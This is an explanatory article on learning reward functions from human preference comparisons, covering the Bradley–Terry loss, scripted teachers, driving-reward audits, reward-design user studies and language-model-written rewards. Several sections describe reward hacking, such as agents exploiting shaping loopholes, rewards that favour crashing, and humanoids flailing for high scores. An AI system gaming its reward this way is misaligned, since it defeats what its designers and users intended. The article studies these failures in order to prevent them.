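# Learning rewards from human preferences instead of writing them by hand, and the cost of asking people

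## Rewards, comparisons and how one is learned from the other

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods train a machine to do a task when nobody has written a formula for what counts as doing it well. People watch pairs of short clips of the machine's behaviour and pick the one they prefer. An algorithm infers a rule for scoring behaviour from their choices, and the machine learns to score highly under that rule. Researchers have tried these methods mostly on simulated robots and video games. A better-known relative, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), played a large part in training language models. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) treat RLHF as the wider category, which also includes corrections, ratings and comments in plain language, while preference-based reinforcement learning uses only relative judgements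 such as comparisons and rankings.

### The agent and its reward

For example, a simulated robot arm might have to press a button. The *agent* is the program that controls the arm. At each time step it receives a *state*, here a list of numbers giving the positions of the gripper and the button, and chooses an *action*, a small movement of the gripper. The simulator then computes the next state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, usually a neural network that takes a state and outputs a probability for each possible action. A *trajectory* is one run from the first state to the last, and a *segment* is an unbroken part of a trajectory.

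Nothing so far makes pressing the button better than waving about beside it. The simulator computes where the arm goes, and it does the same for an arm that never touches anything. Somebody has to add the goal from outside. In reinforcement learning the goal comes in as a *reward function*, a rule $r(s,a)$ that gives the agent a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The sum of these numbers over a trajectory is the *return*:

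$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}\,r(s_h,a_h)$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less (at $\gamma=1$ all steps count equally). The agent adjusts its policy by trial and error to increase its expected return.

Usually a designer writes the reward function by hand. For the button, the designer might add a term for the distance between gripper and button to a term for how far the button has moved, and choose a weight for each. Agents sometimes get a high return in ways the designer never intended, which researchers call reward hacking. The case for doing without hand-written rewards depends largely on how often this happens.

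### Demonstrations, ratings, comparisons

Most methods that replace a hand-written reward formula with human judgment ask people about a small sample of behaviour and train a function to score the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) rules out having a person enter a reward at every step, because the kind of agent it studies needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and no one can score all of it. The amount of human feedback has to fall by several orders of magnitude.

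People can give that small sample of information in several forms. One is a demonstration, in which they steer the arm to the button themselves. The agent can then copy the actions directly, or an algorithm can infer a reward function that would explain them, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Demonstrations carry a lot of information, but somebody has to be able to perform the task, and a person cannot easily steer a machine with many joints and no resemblance to a human body. Kaufmann and colleagues add that an agent that learns from demonstrations struggles to do better than its demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

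*Ratings* require less of people, who only watch the agent and give a number, or just "good" or "bad". Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, report a case in which an agent trained on such feedback outperformed its trainers, so trainers need only be able to judge the behaviour. The difficulty is interpreting the ratings. TAMER, one system they review, treats a rating as a fixed reward for that action in that state. COACH, another, treats it as a judgement relative to how well the agent currently behaves, so trainers praise the same action less as the agent improves. These interpretations lead to different learning rules, and whether an algorithm converges depends critically on whether its interpretation matches how trainers actually give ratings.

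With a *comparison*, the person doesn't have to keep a personal rating scale consistent over time, because they judge the two clips against each other. But a choice between two clips gives at most one bit of information, and Kaufmann and colleagues cite work showing that reward functions learned from so little information can rely on features that merely correlate with good behaviour. This is why the number of comparisons matters so much in this field.

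### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues set out the version of the method that most later work builds on. It keeps two neural networks, the policy and a *reward model*, which takes in a state and an action and predicts a reward. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the sum of *predicted* rewards.
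2. The system cuts pairs of segments out of the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person as clips, one or two seconds long in their experiments.
3. The system refits the reward model to all the answers it has collected so far.

The person gives a *preference label*, which says that the first clip is better, that the second is better, or that the two are equal. If the person says they cannot compare the clips, the system discards the pair. None of the three processes has to wait for the others, so the arm can keep practising when nobody is labelling.

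In the button task, the first clips show mostly random twitching. Suppose the gripper drifts towards the button in one clip, and the person prefers that clip. After a few such answers, the reward model gives slightly higher rewards to states where the gripper is near the button, the policy shifts towards those states, and the next clips show the arm hovering close by. As the behaviour becomes more specific, the person can make more specific comparisons, first preferring contact to hovering and later a full press to a light touch.

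Unlike in standard reinforcement learning, the reward keeps changing while the agent learns from it, so experience that earned a high score earlier may deserve a low one now. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose learning algorithms that tolerate a changing reward. PEBBLE, a later system that *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses as a baseline, stores all past experience and rescores it each time the reward model changes.

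### From answers to numbers

The reward model has to give a number for every single step, yet the labels only say which of two whole segments somebody liked better. The bridge is an assumption about how people choose, the *Bradley–Terry model*, which statisticians developed in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write $\hat r$ for the reward model, and let $\hat R^1$ and $\hat R^2$ be its predicted rewards summed over segments $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$. The predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

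$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{e^{\hat R^1}}{e^{\hat R^1}+e^{\hat R^2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R^1-\hat R^2)}}$$

The second form shows that only the difference between the sums matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

Fitting the reward model then means making the predictions agree with the answers. Let $\mu(1)$ and $\mu(2)$ encode the label: 1 and 0 if the person chose the first segment, 0 and 1 if they chose the second, one half each for "equal". The *cross-entropy loss* for one comparison is

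$$-\mu(1)\log\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]-\mu(2)\log\hat P[\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1]$$

with natural logarithms, and training changes the weights of the network to lower the total over all labels.

Suppose the reward model's outputs sum to 2.0 over a clip in which the arm touches the button and 1.0 over a clip in which it hovers. Then $e^{2.0}\approx 7.39$, $e^{1.0}\approx 2.72$, and the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is $7.39/10.11$, or 73%. If they do prefer it, the loss is $-\log 0.73\approx 0.31$. If they prefer the hovering arm, it is $-\log 0.27\approx 1.31$. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the two sums has magnitude 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the less expected answer produces a correction almost three times as large. Sums of 102 and 101 would give the same results, because only the gap affects the prediction.

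The loss depends only on each clip's total predicted reward. So if the arm hesitates for most of the clip and makes contact in the last few steps, a single label cannot show which part the person liked. The reward model can learn this only from many comparisons in which contact and hesitation appear in different combinations. Longer clips make this harder, though they also give the person more context to judge by.

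The formula also assumes that a person weighs every moment of the clip equally and almost never errs when the gap is large. At a gap of 3 it predicts agreement 95% of the time, and the predicted error rate goes to zero as the gap grows. But people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that any answer is random, which keeps the predicted probability below 95% and limits the harm one mistake can do. The basic method remains in use despite these assumptions. *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes Bradley–Terry with cross-entropy as the usual way to learn the reward, before proposing an alternative.

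### Labels during training or before it

In the loop above, labelling is *online*, meaning that the clips come from what the agent is doing now and the answers affect what it does next. If the agent discovers some odd behaviour that the reward model scores too highly, a person will soon see clips of it and can mark it down. But people must be on call throughout training, and the agent has to try things out, which is harmless in a simulator but less safe with a real robot arm near people.

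*Offline* methods learn from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour, without acting. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual procedure. People label some pairs of recorded segments, an algorithm fits a reward model to those labels, and the reward model then scores a much larger set of unlabelled recordings. Finally, an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm learns a policy from the scored data.

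The recordings need not show the task. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) took recordings of a simulated point-shaped robot travelling between random places in a maze and collected preferences for moving anticlockwise. The resulting policy circled the whole maze indefinitely, although no recorded segment contained a complete lap. They also found a reason to be careful with offline results in general. When they replaced every reward in existing offline benchmarks with zero or a constant, the agent did about as well as with the true reward, or better, in many of them. A good score on such data is no evidence that the reward model learned anything, because the score depends mostly on the quality of the recordings.

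An offline method cannot collect new behaviour. If the recordings never show the arm jamming the button, people have no chance to judge that jamming is bad. Pace and Schölkopf (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, partly address this by fitting a model of the environment to the recordings and asking people about behaviour simulated in that model. Their guarantees on the number of samples still depend on how well the recordings cover what the best policy would do.

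### Query budgets and scripted teachers

The *query budget* is the number of comparisons people are asked to make for one task. A method's *feedback efficiency* is how well its agent performs for a given budget. Lee and colleagues measure it at different budgets by dividing the agent's average return by that of an agent trained directly on the hand-written reward. A value of 1 means that the two agents earned the same average return.

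This measurement needs a hand-written reward, which can also be used to answer comparisons in place of a person. A *scripted teacher* is a program that adds up the benchmark's hand-written reward over each segment and picks the segment with the larger sum. Christiano and colleagues call theirs a synthetic oracle, Lee and colleagues speak of simulated human teachers, and *RIME* (2024), among others, uses "scripted teacher". Because a program answers at once and costs nothing, researchers can repeat an experiment ten times with different settings, which would not be feasible with paid labellers.

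An always-correct teacher is a poor stand-in for a person, so Lee and colleagues defined several flawed ones, each departing from the perfect version in one respect:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the segment with the larger summed reward |
| Stochastic | Picks at random, with the Bradley–Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | Gives the oracle's answer, but reverses it one time in ten |
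| Skip | Discards the pair if neither segment earns enough reward |
| Equal | Answers "equal" if the two sums are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |

The stochastic teacher uses the Bradley–Terry formula with the summed rewards multiplied by a "rationality constant" $\beta$. For the clips in the worked example, worth 2.0 and 1.0, the probability of preferring the better clip is 73% with $\beta=1$, as before, 88% with $\beta=2$, and 50% with $\beta=0$. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the teacher approaches the oracle, which always prefers the better clip, however small the difference. The myopic teacher gives more weight to later steps, multiplying the reward by 0.9 for each step back from the end of the clip, so a step ten before the end counts about a third as much as the last one.

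The two algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested did fairly well when the labels were correct but often did badly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers. On a hard walking task, the skip and equal teachers were more useful than the oracle, perhaps because a forced choice between two nearly identical clips provides little information.

Even the flawed scripted teachers only add noise or blind spots to the hand-written reward, whereas people also care about things the formula leaves out. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that human and scripted teachers often disagree on the same pairs. In one example, from a task where a simulated four-legged robot navigates a maze, the person chose correctly by considering which way the robot was heading, which the scripted teacher failed to take into account. Results with scripted labels are decent evidence of how efficiently an algorithm recovers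 a known formula from comparisons, but much weaker evidence of how many questions a person would have to answer, and weaker still of whether that person would be happy with the outcome.

### Before 2017

Preference-based reinforcement learning has used simulated judges from the start. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the field to two groups that arrived at it independently in 2011. One group, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag in France, wrote *Preference-Based Policy Learning* with swarm robotics in mind, where an engineer may know what the swarm should achieve but not what each robot should do. Their robot demonstrated a complete run, an expert ranked it against earlier runs, and a score learned from these rankings guided the search for the next candidate. In a simulated maze, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when the search used the expert's rankings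 directly. The expert was a program that favoured whichever run got closer to the goal or reached it sooner.

Their follow-up the next year, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), aimed to ask fewer questions. It chose each new demonstration by how much the expert's answer was likely to improve the best policy found so far. They tested this, again with a program as the expert, on two small problems: driving an underpowered car out of a valley and setting drug doses in a simple mathematical model of cancer treatment. On both, it took about 15 rankings to match inverse reinforcement learning, which started with an expert's demonstration and needed 7 rounds on the first problem and 2 on the second.

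The other group, around Johannes Fürnkranz and Eyke Hüllermeier, compared single actions. According to Akrour and colleagues, the algorithm tries each action available in a state, follows the current policy to the end, and ranks the actions by their outcomes.

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli introduced short clips in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, also from 2012. They showed an automated expert pairs of brief runs from the same starting state, only ten steps long in some tasks, and inferred a target policy from the answers without learning a reward. Their four test problems included balancing a pole on a cart and keeping a bicycle upright. On the car problem, 50 well-chosen questions did as well as more than 500 random ones, but on two of the other problems, choosing questions carefully hardly helped.

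All of these systems relied on compact descriptions of behaviour. Wilson and colleagues picked the features themselves, such as the car's position, its speed and products of the two. Christiano and colleagues describe the features in Akrour's work as hand-coded too, but that is not quite right for the 2011 and 2012 papers, in which an algorithm grouped the robot's raw sensor and motor readings into clusters and the score was a weighted sum of the time spent in each. Either way, the learned function was simple and the problems were small. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted sums with deep neural networks, worked with simulated bodies that had dozens of moving parts, and had real people judge the behaviour. They also showed clips of a second or two, whereas Akrour and colleagues had shown whole trajectories. They estimated that this took about a hundred times as many comparisons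 but less than ten times as much human time, so the number of comparisons is hard to compare between studies unless the clips are of similar length.

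## Surveys, audits and user studies of hand-written rewards

The usual argument for learning rewards from comparisons has three premises:

1. Designers often cannot write down, as a formula, what they want an agent to do.
2. Agents exploit the difference between the formula and what the designer wanted.
3. People can tell which of two behaviours is better when they see both, even if they could not have described the better one in advance.

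If all three hold, it makes sense to infer the reward from people's choices between behaviours. Researchers have checked the first two by auditing published reward functions and watching experts write new ones.

Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most researchers report results on established benchmarks, which come with a reward function. Much of the field therefore rarely has to deal with the difficulty of writing one, which arises when somebody wants to train an agent for a new purpose.

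### Nineteen papers on self-driving cars

Driving is a good test case because most adults can recognize good driving but it is hard to put into numbers. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a designer who measures progress as the fraction of the route completed. A car that always stops exactly halfway would average 50%, the same as a car that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Passengers would prefer the second car because it sometimes gets them to their destination.

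The main part of their paper is an audit of 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving. They included every such paper they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and several from driving journals and conferences. They tried to reconstruct the full reward function for ten of the papers, mostly by writing to the researchers, because only one of the ten thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a trip.

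Of the 19 papers reviewed, 13 used *reward shaping*, which adds extra rewards for behaviour that should help the agent learn, on top of the reward for what the designer actually wants. Designers are tempted to do this because an untrained agent learns almost nothing from a reward that comes only at the destination. In these papers, agents earned points for overtaking or lost them for changing lanes, leaving the middle of the lane or not steering straight. These are reasonable rules of thumb, but each is sometimes wrong. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, also applies when the car moves over to give an erratic pedestrian more room.

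Shaping can also create loopholes. If the robot arm from the button task earns a point for every centimetre it moves towards the button and loses nothing for moving away, it can earn points forever by going back and forth. This is a simple case of reward hacking, a term Knox and colleagues dislike because it blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed formula. Subtracting a point for every centimetre of retreat closes this loophole, since a round trip then earns nothing. A small literature covers shaping methods that are guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, eight used shaping, and none of the eight discussed any such guarantee or separated the shaping from the true reward.

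Their most striking test uses only arithmetic to compare two trips. In one, the car drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other, it stays parked. Presumably everyone prefers the parked car. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the calculation, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return.

One of the seven is the reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 points if the car ends up entirely in the other lane, and 0.00002 points for a collision with maximum damage. For a car that accelerates to 60 km/h, covers half of a 1 km route and is then wrecked in the opposite lane, the sum is

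$$500 + 0.05\times 60 - 2 - 0.00002 \approx 501$$

One of the two that passed is a reward for crossing a road junction. It subtracts 0.01 points for each 0.2-second time step and 10 points for a collision, and adds 1 point for getting across. A normal crossing takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps, so a crash halfway through gives $10\times(-0.01)-10=-10.1$. Waiting until the 20-second limit gives $100\times(-0.01)=-1$.

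| Trip | Return under the CARLA reward | Return under the junction reward |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes halfway | 501 | −10.1 |
| Stays parked | 0 | −1 |
| Arrives safely | 1,003 | 0.8 |

Under the CARLA reward, wrecking the car loses the agent as many points as stopping 0.02 millimetres short. The agent has some reason to avoid a crash, because a crash ends the trip and forfeits the points for the remaining 500 metres. But it has no reason to stay parked, even if driving is certain to end in a crash.

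The junction reward puts the three trips in the right order, so the next question is how much risk it allows. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that end safely. Driving and waiting are equally good when

$$0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p) = -1$$

which gives $p = 9.1/10.9 \approx 0.83$, or about five safe crossings per crash. Since a crossing is only about 20 metres long, the agent does better by driving than by waiting even if it crashes every 110 metres. The strictest of the nine rewards allows roughly one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

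These figures depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, but the gaps are so wide that better assumptions would hardly change how the rewards rank crashing against staying parked. One of the seven failures should count for little because the reward was for a racing video game. Small crash penalties also have a practical defence, since a large penalty may teach an agent that still drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this happens, but they would start with a small penalty and raise it as the driving improves. What counts as acceptable driving shouldn't depend on the agent's current skill.

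Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained an agent, looked at what it did, and changed the weights or the terms until they were satisfied. This may be why Knox and colleagues found no spectacular reward hacking in the driving papers, since a designer who sees the car going round in circles will fix the formula. One group did report a milder case, in which its racing agent failed to take the best line through corners partly because it was rewarded for staying in the middle of the track.

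The audit is good evidence for the first premise but much weaker evidence for the second, because the crash test only shows what the formulas reward on paper. Nobody trained an agent to see whether it would take the risks its reward allows. The test also relies on the third premise, because Knox and colleagues identified the bad formulas by comparing two trips that everybody ranks the same way.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

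In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched people design rewards, because an audit cannot show where in the process designers go wrong. They first surveyed 24 experienced practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. They then gave 30 people an hour each to train an agent on a deliberately simple task. Calling this group "experts" is slightly generous, since it included seven advanced undergraduates as well as 17 PhD students and one postdoc. All of them had either worked with reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth.

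The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and must then go back to the water. The goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible.

A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. Setting them to 0, 0, 1 and 1 expresses the goal exactly. Every available algorithm could learn from those values, but 97% of the participants still shaped their reward.

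Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy under each participant's reward and checked whether it spent as much time fed as the best policy under the true goal. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The participants knew that the positions varied and that their reward had to work for all of them, so 16 of the 30 (53%) had failed to encode the task.

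The main cause was that participants scored states one at a time. One participant, P25, reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and scored them 1 and −1. Being hungry but not thirsty seemed better than the reverse, so P25 gave it 0.3 and the reverse −0.35. This ranking of situations is sensible, but an agent maximises the sum of rewards over the whole run, and under these scores the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever.

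A rough calculation shows why. An agent that stays at the water earns about 0.3 points per step. Suppose the food is nine steps away, as in the hardest layout of the smaller grid, and the agent is lucky enough to reach it before getting thirsty. It earns $9\times 0.3=2.7$ points on the way and about 10 more from ten steps of eating, until it gets thirsty. It then loses 9 points walking back hungry and thirsty. The round trip earns less than 4 points over nearly 30 steps, or about 0.13 per step, less than half of what the agent would have earned by staying at the water.

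According to Booth and colleagues, 83% of the participants weighed up states in this way, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One participant, P23, explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still gave that state 0.5 points, and the reward failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

Trial and error also led participants to fit rewards to particular learning algorithms. Booth and colleagues call a submitted reward overfitted if the participant had earlier tried one that worked clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. By this definition, 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted. Another eight were excluded because they had tried only one reward or submitted one that failed even in the easiest layout. The threshold is fairly low, since a gap of 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes,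 or 4 steps per 200-step episode, is enough with just one algorithm. Some gaps were much larger, such as that of P20, who discarded a reward with which one algorithm collected about 138,000 fed steps and submitted one with which it collected about 1,000.

A computational experiment in the same paper gives stronger evidence of overfitting. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions using Q-learning at different settings, and at each setting ranked them by how well the agent did at the real task. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Changing only the discount factor or the learning rate produced values between 0.04 and 0.12. A designer who picks a reward because it trained a good agent therefore has little reason to expect it to work at other settings.

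The participants could have written down what they wanted, because the instructions had told them and the right answer was four digits long. They went wrong when they tried to make the reward easier to learn from, which was unnecessary in this toy task but is often necessary in harder ones. A more accurate version of the first premise would be that designers struggle to write a reward that both expresses the goal and is practical to learn from. This is narrower than the claim that people cannot describe what they want, and it is better supported.

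People who compare clips never assign numbers to states, but they can still make the same mistake, depending on the clips. A short clip of the agent drinking may well look better than one of it walking hungry and thirsty across the grid, and a person who judges only what is on screen would repeat P25's error. Another approach, inverse reward design, keeps the hand-written reward but treats it as a clue to what the designer meant.

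### Rewards written by language models

If people are bad at writing reward functions, perhaps a language model could write them instead. This is the main rival to learning from comparisons, and it started to work well in 2023 with Eureka, a system that Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Eureka*. It automates the trial and error:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the source code of the simulator, without the existing reward, and writes 16 reward functions as short programs.
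2. The system trains an agent with each one and measures how well the agent does the task.
3. It keeps the best reward and writes a summary of how each term in it changed during training.
4. GPT-4 reads the summary and writes 16 improved versions, and the cycle repeats, for five rounds in all.

The summary matters because a success rate alone doesn't show which reward term is causing problems. Without the summary, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

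Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with human-written ones on 29 simulated robot tasks. The human-written rewards came with the benchmarks and were the work of the researchers who had designed the tasks. In the abstract, Ma and colleagues report that Eureka did better on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. In the results section, they report that Eureka matched or beat the human-written reward on all nine tasks of one benchmark and 15 of 20 on the other. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the figure in the abstract seems to include ties. Eureka could try up to 80 rewards in each run, while the benchmark designers' rewards were fixed, but the training settings had been tuned to suit the human-written rewards.

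Eureka did even better on a selection of tasks when it started from the human-written reward. Ma and colleagues suspect that designers generally know which quantities matter, such as the distance to an object, but are less skilled at combining them into a reward. This is consistent with what Booth and colleagues observed.

In step 2, Eureka needs a measure of success to pick the best reward, and on these benchmarks people had already written one. Such a measure is often easier to write than a reward to learn from, because it can be as simple as "the cup has turned 180 degrees". But someone still has to define what they want, and the search will favour whatever scores well on that definition. Ma and colleagues saw this when they trained a simulated humanoid to run, once with the standard measure of success and once with a person's written comments on its gait. The second version ran more slowly,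 but a large majority of the 20 people who watched both preferred it.

Later systems have tried to do without a formula for success. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model writes rewards for a racing game, and AI models compare the trained drivers in pairs. The Bradley–Terry model turns the comparisons into a ranking, and a person comments on the winner. Although this approach is an alternative to preference learning, it also uses preferences, but to choose between reward programs instead of fitting a neural network.

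By 2026 there were more than a dozen such systems, and it was hard to tell which of their many refinements mattered. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six of them on 21 tasks, with equal training budgets for all but one, using a benchmark built for the purpose called BIRD. It also tests 30 design choices, of which only four clearly helped. In one of its examples, the button task, Claude Opus 5 wrote eight reward functions that all passed the automatic checks. After training, the best agent pressed the button in 89% of trials and the worst never did. Current language models can evidently write plausible rewards, but finding out which ones work still requires training agents on them.

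The BIRD paper repeats the finding of earlier papers that rewards from these systems typically far surpass human-written ones, but its own experiments don't include that comparison. To assess the resulting behaviour, two people watched 257 clips of trained agents and rated each for completion (whether the task was done) and, on all but one of the benchmarks, for naturalness (whether it was done the way the rater expected).

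The worst results came from HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's hand-written reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Many of the humanoids flailed frantically. The researchers then wrote two simple programs by hand, one that made the humanoid hop while facing backwards and one that made it rock in place, and these earned about as much. The language models had written new reward formulas, but most of the systems still used the benchmark's flawed reward to choose the best results.

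A simulated care robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on its hand-written reward, even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons. That is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. Contact force is hard to see on video, so a person judging only clips might have missed it too.

Both raters were authors of the paper and knew its purpose, although they did not know which system had produced each clip. They agreed well on completion (a correlation of 0.83) but less well on naturalness (0.54). The lower agreement would make conclusions about naturalness shaky for most tasks, but the HumanoidBench ratings were nearly unanimous, with 70 of 73 at the very bottom of the naturalness scale. HumanoidBench was also the extreme case. Across all the tasks, the raters thought that 75 clips showed the task largely or fully completed,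 and only 11 of these looked clearly unnatural to them.

This is better evidence for the second premise than the driving audit, because here trained agents earned high rewards for behaviour that nobody wanted. The language models make the search for a reward faster and more thorough, but that can't fix a flawed measure of success, because a more thorough search is more likely to find any loophole in it. The BIRD researchers expect the gap between scores and natural behaviour to widen as these systems improve, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback.

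### Hand-tuned weights against learned ones

None of this shows that comparisons would have produced better rewards. Knox and colleagues were also wary of learned rewards, mainly because they saw no obvious way to check one without already knowing the right reward. They thought it unacceptable to trust learned rewards blindly in a car, and suggested running tests like the crash comparison on them too.

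Designers can also write part of a reward by hand and use comparisons for the rest. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) have the designer list the goals of a task and keep asking why each one matters, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time", for example. The designer then picks something measurable, such as the length of the trip in seconds. Comparisons between hypothetical outcomes are used only to set the weights, and each answer rules out about half of those remaining. The designer would then not have to set the weights by hand, the step that gave Booth's participants so much trouble. The method is still only theoretical, and it assumes reliable answers, because a single wrong one would rule out the correct weights.

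*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. The task was Lunar Lander, a simple simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down on a pad. The reward has eight terms, and the designer sets their weights. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips and picked the better landing in each. Eleven practitioners with master's degrees or doctorates then saw 15 of these pairs and tried to find weights that matched the researcher's preferences.

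Five of the practitioners saw only the returns that their weights gave to each clip. Agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of runs on average. The standard error was also 20 percentage points, as it would be if one person's weights always worked and the other four's never did. The other six practitioners also saw a score between −1 and 1 for how well their reward agreed with the researcher's choices, and their agents succeeded in 63% of runs. An earlier paper, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), had tested the same score with people choosing between ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty.

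Muslimani and colleagues also let an algorithm set the eight weights, by fitting them to all 148 comparisons:

| Who or what set the weights | Runs that landed on the pad |
|---|---|
| Practitioners without the agreement score | 20% |
| Practitioners with the agreement score | 63% |
| Algorithm, standard cross-entropy loss | 50% |
| Algorithm, loss based on the agreement score | 70% |
| The simulation's original designers | 100% |

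The algorithm with the new loss did significantly better than the unaided practitioners, and about as well as those who had the score. It also saved labour, since the practitioners had each changed their weights 40 to 50 times. But the hand-written reward that came with the simulation did best, which shows that a carefully made formula can beat one learned from 148 comparisons, at least on a task that people have had years to get right.

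The comparison was somewhat unfair to the practitioners. They saw only about a tenth of the labelled pairs and had to guess someone else's preferences. They also couldn't train an agent and watch what it did, which is how designers normally find their mistakes. The person who compared clips was not one of the people who tuned weights, so differences in skill or in understanding of the task could explain part of the result. None of the other studies had the same designers do the same task both by writing a formula and by comparing clips, either.

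## Theory: what comparisons can reveal and how many are needed

Muslimani and colleagues fitted the eight weights of the Lunar Lander reward to 148 comparisons, but agents trained on the hand-written reward still performed better. More comparisons might have closed the gap. However, some differences between reward functions never affect anyone's choices, no matter how many comparisons people make, and detecting the others takes a minimum number of comparisons.

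### What no number of comparisons can reveal

Suppose two reward functions are identical except that the second adds a constant $c$ at every step. Every segment of $k$ steps then gains $kc$ under the second reward. Since only the difference between the segments' sums affects the prediction, comparisons between segments of equal length cannot distinguish the two rewards. Theorists usually fix the constant by convention. For example, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) requires the weights in the reward to add up to zero.

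The constant is harmless if every run lasts equally long, because every policy then gains the same amount, but it can change which policy is best if runs differ in length. Under the junction reward from the driving audit, a safe crossing took 20 steps and returned 0.8, while waiting took 100 steps and returned −1. Adding 0.05 per step raises the return to 1.8 for crossing and 4 for waiting, so the best policy is now to wait at the junction until time runs out.

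The scale of the reward is also a convention. If a person's rationality constant $\beta$ is 1, a reward gap of 1 between two clips gives a 73% chance of choosing the better one, but a gap of 0.5 gives the same chance if $\beta$ is 2. We can infer only the product of $\beta$ and the gap from the person's answers. Setting $\beta=1$ fixes the unit, and this choice is harmless because doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

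A person who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward than one who never does. If people choose a touch over hovering 73% of the time and a full press over a touch 88% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that the second difference in reward is twice the first. An infallible teacher would choose the better clip every time and reveal only the order. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. With unlimited answers and noise that follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, comparisons between segments of every length determine the reward of everything that can happen in the environment. This includes any constant added to the reward at every step, because it adds different amounts to segments of different lengths.

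Knowing only the order of outcomes is not always enough to choose between actions when their outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a slow approach always ends in a touch, while a fast lunge ends in a full press half the time and in hovering the other half. If hovering is worth 0, a touch 1 and a press 3, the lunge is better because it averages 1.5 and the slow approach averages 1. If a press is worth only 1.5, the lunge averages 0.75 and the slow approach is better. A teacher who compares the outcomes without making mistakes gives the same answers in both cases.

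Comparisons between complete runs leave one more ambiguity. Give each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, such as minus the distance between gripper and button, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a complete run, the added terms cancel, except for one that depends on the starting state. If all starting states have the same score, every run gains the same amount, so the choices between runs don't change. The best policy doesn't change either. This is the safe kind of shaping from the previous section, in which leaving a state and returning to it earns no extra reward.

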